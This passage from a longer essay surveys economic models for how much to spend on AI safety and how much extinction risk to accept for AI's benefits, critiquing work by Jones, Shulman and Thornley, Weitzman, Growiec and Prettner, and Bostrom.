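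## Economic models of how much to spend on safety

A government can't work out how much to spend on preventing deaths from an estimate of expected deaths alone. US agencies that regulate cars and pollution solve this problem by assigning a dollar value to each death averted. Some economists have used that value to calculate a budget for AI safety.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from the choices people make about small risks to themselves. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. It isn't what anyone would pay to save a particular person, or what a person would accept in return for certain death.

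Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways of measuring the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or look at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wage data. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

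The $10 million figure is meant for small risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death probably couldn't pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance. So we can't multiply $10 million by Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI to find what people would pay.

### Jones's calculation

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's US output per head, which is about $85,000. He cites COVID-19 as a precedent. It had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity while trying to avoid it.

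The model has a typical person who divides their income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person should keep adding to x until

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the utility lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the amount by which that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by βV, the discounted utility of the rest of the person's life. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes

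s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it plausible that 1% more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its level, which makes effectiveness 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1%. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. The product is

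0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

so it could be worth spending about 1.8% of GDP on safety. None of this depends on future generations.

The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with diminishing returns. At baseline, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and each further year's GDP would remove half of what was left of it. The table shows the best level of spending when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

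| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk is 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
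| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The best budget falls to zero at a risk of 0.1%, because even the first dollar costs more than the safety it buys is worth. It is also zero at a risk of 1% if spending can remove only a tenth of that risk. More effective spending can make the best budget smaller. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, the best budget is smaller than at baseline, because less money is enough to remove most of that risk.

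Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random values for the main assumptions, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and optimal spending was zero in only 13% of the runs.

A government that doesn't know which run describes the real world should choose the one budget that does best in expectation across all the possibilities, rather than the average over these runs. Suppose a safety project costs $10 billion, is useless if half finished, and has an even chance of being worth building. The best budget is $10 billion if the project is worth building and nothing if it isn't, but the average is $5 billion, which would pay for only a useless half of the project.

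### A problem with the units

The shares in the table also look too high by Jones's own standard. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs a person about 1.6 years' consumption, or $88,000, and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million by the end of the decade, because the person then has fewer years left, so this reduction in risk is worth only about $25,000.

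The likely cause is that the equations in the March 2025 draft count the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. Counting the cost of all ten years changes the results as much as making the risk a tenth as large. The best level of spending at a 1% risk is then zero, which is what Jones finds for a 0.1% risk. At a 5% risk, the median in AI Impacts' survey of researchers, the best level is about 8% of GDP a year.

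The rough calculation needs the same correction, which reduces 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%. For the United States, that is about $56 billion a year. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times article, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. So Jones, quoted in Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school, could still be right that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". But this now depends on the effectiveness of 0.01, because under the full model's less generous assumption, the same risk justifies no spending at all.

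### How little we know about effectiveness

Jones's formula multiplies the effectiveness of safety spending by the risk, so a tenfold error in one matters as much as a tenfold error in the other. Researchers have surveyed thousands of people about the risk, but for effectiveness Jones offers a judgment of what seems plausible and a range of values to try.

His two assumptions about effectiveness differ greatly at today's level of spending. If the world spends $100 million a year, a 1% increase is $1 million. With an effectiveness of 0.01, that $1 million lowers a 1% risk by one in a million, as much as the hypothetical $1 billion programme in the earlier comparison with malaria nets. On the full model's baseline curve, it lowers the risk by about one in nine billion.

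| Effect of an extra $1 million | Effectiveness of 0.01 | Baseline of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk | 1 in a million | 1 in 9 billion |
| American lives saved in expectation | 340 | 0.04 |
| Cost per American life | About $3,000 | About $26 million |
| Lives saved worldwide in expectation | 8,000 | 0.9 |
| Cost per life worldwide | $125 | About $1.1 million |

The two columns differ by a factor of about 9,000, even though both start from a 1% risk. Jones probably had much larger budgets in mind when he suggested 0.01, so the first column may be too optimistic. The second may be too pessimistic, because the first million dollars can pay for the most promising research. The spending fails an ordinary US cost-benefit test at $26 million per American life. At $1.1 million per life worldwide, it would pass if the government valued foreigners' lives as highly as Americans'.

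The economist Danial Lashkari put two question marks over the 0.01 in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, his slides on Jones's paper. He also doubts that we can separate spending on safety from slowing AI down, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how fast AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans says that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable.

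That seems too strong, since people can also fund research on alignment and on monitoring AI systems, though nobody knows how much this research lowers the risk of extinction. But if slowing down is the main remedy, people give up income and medicines they would otherwise have had, and Jones's safety budget doesn't include that loss. He modelled this trade-off separately in 2024.

### What people pay to avoid extinction

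Judith Chevalier, another economist, finds Jones's call for significant investment hard to dispute but questions how he values the lives at stake. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she points out that people reveal the value of a statistical life through choices that mainly protect themselves, when most others will survive. Jones has to assume that losing everyone is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Extinction could be worse than that, because nobody would be born afterwards, but people may not be willing to pay even the sum of the individual values to prevent it.

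Chevalier therefore looks at what the United States has spent on protection from asteroids. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier guesses that such work has halved the danger at a cost of about $3 billion. Over ten years, this lowers an American's risk of being killed by an asteroid by about 1.2 in 100,000, which saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation. That is about $750,000 per life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million.

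This figure is rough. It counts an asteroid that destroys one American city as though it killed everyone in the country. Excluding those smaller asteroids raises the price to about $1.2 million. Including protection after the first ten years would lower it again.

More importantly, paying little for asteroid defence doesn't show that people value their lives less when everyone is in danger, because the defence may simply have been cheap. Chevalier's inference holds only if another $3 billion would have bought about as much safety as the first $3 billion, so that stopping there meant choosing to accept the remaining risk. Voters also may not have understood the danger well enough to demand more. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, only 9% of American adults said NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence.

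Spending on asteroids is better evidence of what governments are likely to do than of what they ought to do. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so when their government reduces the risk of extinction, most of the people it protects live elsewhere. Other countries can benefit without paying. With AI, they could also increase the danger by racing ahead while the United States holds back. AI companies have a similar problem. Jones told Gilson that each one may keep racing because slowing down alone wouldn't stop the others, and suggested a tax on AI chips to fund safety research.

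### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular package of measures is worth its price, rather than what the ideal budget would be. They want an argument that a democratic government could accept. A government that gave overwhelming moral weight to the loss of all future generations would have to impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject this. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, citizens would pay only about as much as their own safety is worth to them.

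Their package would cost at most $400 billion over ten years and covers pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation takes four steps:

- With fewer than nine billion people alive, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
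- Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If all the benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit is well above the cost, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. If the reduction is 0.5 percentage points, which the two consider more likely, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost, assuming a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

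The estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest number, as it was for Gowers's institute. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000. This explains what the estimate means but provides no evidence for it. The package fails the test if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points.

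Most of the money would go to biosecurity, where the case is stronger. The two argue that spending on pandemics would be worthwhile even if it prevented only disasters as bad as COVID-19, which happen about once a century. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. On the cautious figures, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about one in 65,000. If the risk is 1%, Jones's effectiveness of 0.01 implies a reduction of about one in 4,000, while his baseline curve implies one in 900,000. Only the first is large enough, by a wide margin, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending on AI safety only if we have some idea how much the money would reduce the risk.

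Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would remove almost as much existential risk as one that gave enormous weight to the future, because it would already fund the best measures and further ones would achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but whichever came second would remove only a quarter of a point. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but we can't infer from it where they begin for AI.

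### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these calculations put a finite value on the worst outcome. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out what can happen without that limit. He asked how much people would give up today to guarantee themselves one extra unit of consumption in the future. The extra unit would be most valuable if they had almost nothing, so the answer depends on how likely such a future is.

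Suppose an extra unit of consumption becomes 100 times as valuable each time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level. If each further tenfold fall is 1,000 times less likely than the last, it adds only a tenth as much to the expected value of an extra unit, and we can ignore the most extreme cases. If each is only ten times less likely, it adds ten times as much as the last, and the expected value grows without limit.

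Weitzman's dismal theorem implies that the second pattern is hard to avoid when we have to learn about the danger from limited evidence. If we knew how widely outcomes were spread, the probability of disasters might fall very quickly as they became more extreme. But we have to estimate the spread, and it could be larger than we think. Allowing for this gives the distribution a fat tail, which means that the probability falls slowly instead. In Weitzman's model, each further tenfold fall in consumption eventually becomes only slightly less likely than the last, however much data we have. The amount people would give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is then infinite, so cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

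Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and tying it to something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. If that value is 1,000 times yearly consumption and a catastrophe that ends all life has a 0.5% chance of happening, people should pay up to 83% of their consumption to avoid it. If the value is 100 times yearly consumption, the figure falls to 33%. Nobody knows which value to use, and the choice can affect the answer more than anything scientists discover about the likely outcomes.

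Weitzman was writing about climate change but listed "runaway computer systems" among a few dangers that might be comparable. He thought the theorem mattered less for asteroids, because we know a good deal about how often they hit the Earth. By that standard it should matter a great deal for AI, where we have no similar record.

William Nordhaus, who also studied the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem needs special assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) shows that, in a simpler version of the model, a fat tail makes the total infinite only if people are also sufficiently averse to risk. Nordhaus used falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to calculate that the theorem would require a coefficient of risk aversion of at least about 4, compared with the 2 used in Weitzman's own examples.

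Nordhaus also objects to a utility function under which running out of consumption is infinitely bad. With such a function, people would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. This is the negative version of fanaticism, and most people would take it as a reason to limit how bad the loss can be.

His evidence from past disasters is less convincing for AI. Every country in the data still had an economy to measure afterwards, so we can't use the data to estimate how likely it is that no country will have one. Weitzman argued that we can't learn about the worst outcomes from ordinary experience. He later wrote, in a 2011 article, that he was "far more committed" to the basic ideas than to the details of his model.

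Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem leaves out the effect of policy. If the worst outcomes are equally likely whether or not we act, they shouldn't affect our choice, however terrible they are, so we still need to know how effective the programme would be. If the expected loss is infinite both with and without the programme, the difference between the two is undefined. If we count only people now alive and value each life at $10 million, or any other finite amount, the expected loss is finite and this problem disappears.

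### More than one catastrophe

Governments also have to prepare for pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that we can't assess such dangers one at a time. Even if preventing each one alone is worth the cost, preventing all of them may not be, because paying to avert one changes how much averting the others is worth.

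Weitzman's formula can illustrate this, with a life valued at 100 times yearly consumption. A person's utility is 101 − 1/c, where c is the share of usual consumption they have left, and death has a utility of zero. Suppose two unrelated threats each have a 0.2% chance of killing everyone, and preventing each would cost 15% of usual consumption.

| | Consumption left | Utility lost by paying | Utility gained from safety |
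|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the first threat | 85% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Preventing the second as well | 70% | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Either project is worthwhile alone, but the second isn't worthwhile once people have paid for the first, because they are poorer and losing another 15% hurts them more. Separate agencies for AI and pandemics could each calculate correctly, and together they would still spend too much.

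This matters more when the budgets are larger. Shulman and Thornley's whole package costs about $40 billion a year, or 0.13% of US GDP, so people could still pay for the next measure almost as easily as before. If several threats each warranted spending 15.8% of GDP, the government would have to choose among them.

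## Economic models of how much risk to accept

The surest way to avoid a catastrophe from advanced AI is not to build it, but then we would give up whatever economic growth and medical advances it would bring. Some researchers ask what chance of extinction would be worth accepting for those benefits. Their answers range from about 0.001% to 97%.

### Risk aversion and the ceiling on utility

Extra income matters less to people the richer they are. Economists measure how quickly it loses value with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, θ. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as valuable to them if θ is 1, and a quarter as valuable if θ is 2. A higher θ also makes people less willing to gamble, because a gain adds less utility than an equal loss takes away. (Buchak's rule produces risk aversion differently, by changing the weights on probabilities.) The usual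 formula is

u(c) = (c^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here c is consumption as a multiple of the minimum at which life is worth no more than death, and death has a utility of zero. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of c, so economists call this case log utility.

| Consumption, as a multiple of the minimum | Utility if θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
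| 10 | 2.3 | 1.37 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 0.9999 |
| Ceiling | None | 2 | 1 |

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69, so utility can rise without limit. If θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and all the doublings together can never add more than 1. For any θ above 1, the total gain has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1). People already close to this ceiling have little to gain from growth but would lose everything in an extinction.

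### Ten per cent growth and a one-in-three chance of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the following year, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner who wants to maximise expected utility has to decide how many years to run it. Another year is worth the risk as long as

value of a year of life / a year's consumption < growth / risk = 10% / 1% = 10

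Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, based on a $10 million value of a statistical life spread over 40 remaining years. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption. With log utility, this ratio rises very slowly and reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as they do today. That takes 40 years, by which time there is a 33% chance that the AI has killed everyone. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, quotes Jones as calling this willingness to gamble surprising.

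If θ is 2, the ratio reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner then stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If θ is 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, having accepted a 2% risk.

Jones made up the 1% annual risk, and doubling it changes the answer. Growth divided by risk falls to 5, which is already below 6, so a planner with any of these values of θ should never switch the AI on. Poorer people might disagree. If θ is 2, someone who consumes half the average would still want to run the AI, because they value a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption.

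In a second model, the AI either kills everyone as soon as someone switches it on or never does. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk the planner should accept.

| θ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate | AI brings unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
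| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When θ is 2, people today already have six-sevenths of the maximum possible utility, and ordinary growth will gradually bring them closer to it. Even unlimited consumption can add only about 8% to the value of the future, so a planner should not accept much risk to get it.

This ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer life, because each extra year adds another year's utility. Jones discounts the future at an effective rate of 1% a year, in addition to the 1% death rate. A constant stream of utility is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 times its yearly amount. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 times. Three-quarters of 67 is about 50, so the planner can accept a 25% risk for the medical benefits alone.

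Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones considers a case in which AI brings unlimited consumption and θ is 2, then lowers the effective discount rate to slightly below zero. If AI doesn't affect the death rate, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because the planner gives much more weight to the extra years of life.

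### Thirty per cent growth

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers much faster growth, and argues that it would require an AI takeover, meaning that AI makes the most important decisions, because waiting for people would hold the economy back. Its planner can have 1.75% growth with no risk from AI, or hand over control and get up to 40% growth with some chance that the AI will kill everyone immediately. For growth near the top of that range, *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024), a summary of Jones's work for non-economists, cites a 2021 estimate of about a 30% chance that growth will exceed 30% for at least ten years before 2100.

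Let W₀ be the discounted value of the future without a takeover, and W₁ its value with a takeover that goes well. The planner should accept an extinction risk p if (1 − p) × W₁ is greater than W₀, which means that

p < 1 − W₀/W₁

With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk is about 45% if θ is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and 0.001% if it is 2. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028% for a θ of 1.5, but the table and the later discussion have 0.28%.) Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most estimates of θ for individuals are above 1. Those estimates come from people with ordinary incomes, whereas 30% growth would make everyone about 20 times richer in a decade, and we can't be sure that the same θ would apply at those incomes.

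The model also covers an AI that is friendly at first but certain to kill everyone later. A planner with θ of 1.5 should accept such an AI if the extinction is at least 196 years away. At a 3% discount rate, everything after that date makes up about 0.28% of the value of the future, so the planner considers certain extinction in 196 years about as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction today. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to reject the discount rate, or at least to avoid using it for extinction.

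### What a year of life is worth

If θ is 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk for 10% growth, but Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts only a 0.001% risk for growth three times as fast. The main reason is that the models put people at different distances from the ceiling on utility. Jones sets this distance to match what people pay for their own safety, which makes a year of life worth six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner set it by comparing today's consumption with the minimum, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. That ratio would be reasonable for Americans if the minimum were $1 a year.

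The table's last column keeps their growth and discount rates but sets the value of a year of life at six years' consumption, as in Jones's model.

| θ | Value of a year of life in Growiec and Prettner's model, in years' consumption | Highest acceptable risk | The same, if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

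At $47,000 a year, the last row of their model implies that a year of life is worth more than $2 billion. Nobody pays anything close to that for safety. Using Jones's value instead raises the acceptable risk nearly 7,000-fold without changing θ or any belief about AI. Jones's value may not be appropriate for extinction, as Chevalier objected. But the figures of 0.28% and 0.001% depend on a choice of units that is hard to defend, so they are weak evidence that even a very small risk is unacceptable.

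Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption people should be willing to give up for safety if nobody can stop AI development. With θ of 1, people should permanently give up as much as 87.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The remaining consumption would grow by 30% a year and pass today's level in about seven years, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. To avoid a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk of extinction after 50 years, they should give up about 25%.

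The two economists conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but they assume in their calculations that the money would remove the danger completely.

### Bostrom's 97%

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves consumption aside and counts the years of life that people now alive can expect. Without superintelligence, they have an average of about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07%. If that chance never rose with age, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it increases life expectancy if

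(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation offered to a patient who will soon die of heart disease. Never building it isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

The threshold is so high because the benefit is an enormous number of extra years, all of which count equally. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. A 3% discount rate would lower the threshold to 44% even if people lived for 1,400 years, because it reduces those years to the equivalent of about 33 and the original 40 to about 18.

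Bostrom's calculation shows only that, for people who care only about their life expectancy, launching now at any risk below 97% is better than never launching. Bostrom states that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations", so the paper doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable. Nor does the calculation show that launching now is better than launching later, which Bostrom considers next.

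### When to launch

Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk to 45%. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die of other causes during that year, but launching at once would have had a 50% chance of killing them anyway, so the wait is clearly worthwhile. Each further year removes less risk than the last, and after 9.4 years, when the risk is down to 19%, waiting longer would lose more years of life than it saved.

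The table uses Bostrom's formulas for this case and adds one assumption at a time.

| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None: all years of life count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People discount the future at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life is twice as good after a successful launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Each extra year adds less value than the one before | About 8.5 years | 20% |

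Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the benefit lies centuries away, whereas a failed launch kills people now. If life after the launch would be much better, waiting forgoes some of that improvement, so the best launch date is earlier. Diminishing value makes it later again, because people then have less reason to risk the years they already expect for a very long life. In every row, the planner would launch at a risk far below 97%.

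The speed of safety research matters more than any of these assumptions. If research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year and all years count equally, launching at once is best in the model despite the 50% risk, because people would die faster than the risk fell. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, the best wait is only 3.9 years. We have no good measurements of this speed or of the effectiveness of safety spending.

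The waits in the table are probably too short, because the model overstates how many people die in the meantime. Its death rate of one in 40 a year would mean 200 million deaths annually, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people now alive are not old, so most of their deaths will come in later decades, whereas the model spreads them evenly. A realistic death rate raises the best wait in the first row from 9.4 years to between 15 and 20.

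Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study that system directly. Under that assumption, it is often best to follow what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

### Consent, future people and other values

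In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and Haggstrom argues that launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once. Haggstrom accepts that waiting for everybody to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom's model also averages over people of different ages, whose interests conflict. Suppose again that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying this year would do best to launch once the risk fell below about 32%. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting a year, and should want the risk to be far lower before launch. Bostrom recognises that old, sick and poor people have more reason to hurry, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour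 an earlier launch. But this doesn't entitle anyone to impose the risk on people who would refuse it. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or company heads who seem unusually willing to take existential risks.

Counting future people would greatly change Bostrom's answer. A year's delay loses about 62 million lives. If a successful launch would lead to 10¹⁶ future lives, Bostrom's own lowest estimate from 2013, the delay saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about six in a billion. Thorstad's model shows that we can expect so many lives only if later centuries are much safer than this one. But even a future of 80 billion lives, ten times the present population, would justify a year's delay that lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Bostrom leaves future people for later work.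 Haggstrom suspects that policymakers will take the conclusions literally anyway, and thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish the part without future people first.

Besides how long they live, many people now alive care about things such as whether their family line or culture will continue. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents'. This argument works for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover the wish that humanity should continue, which extinction would defeat and an ordinary death would not.

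Haggstrom guesses that a survey would find most people unwilling to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. That may be right. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people still value their lives, but we can't infer from it that they would risk everybody else's life to extend their own.

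### Whether waiting gives up the benefits

Most of these models compare accepting AI's risks with giving up its benefits forever. If we could have the same benefits a little later, we should demand much more safety before going ahead. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and only then apply a threshold like those in his tables. His θ = 2 planner would accept a 4.9% risk for 10% growth if the alternative were never to have it. But for that planner, a year's delay would reduce the value of the future by only about 0.2%, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.65 points to be worthwhile.

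Some of the medical benefits may not require superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if less powerful AI or ordinary research found an effective treatment for ageing, it could make sense to wait much longer for superintelligence. If death rates from ageing fell by 90%, for example, a 50-year wait would be less risky for people than a ten-year wait is now.

A pause might also become permanent. Bostrom lists several other ways it could go wrong, including development moving to secret military programmes or to less careful countries, and governments building an oppressive system to enforce it. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk, and a pause has a one-in-ten chance of never ending. If AI would extend life to 1,400 years and we don't discount the future, the pause has to bring the risk down to about 11% to be worthwhile, even before we count the people who die during it. Jones's planner,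 who expects only faster growth from AI, would accept less than about half a percentage point of added extinction risk to avoid the same chance of a permanent pause.
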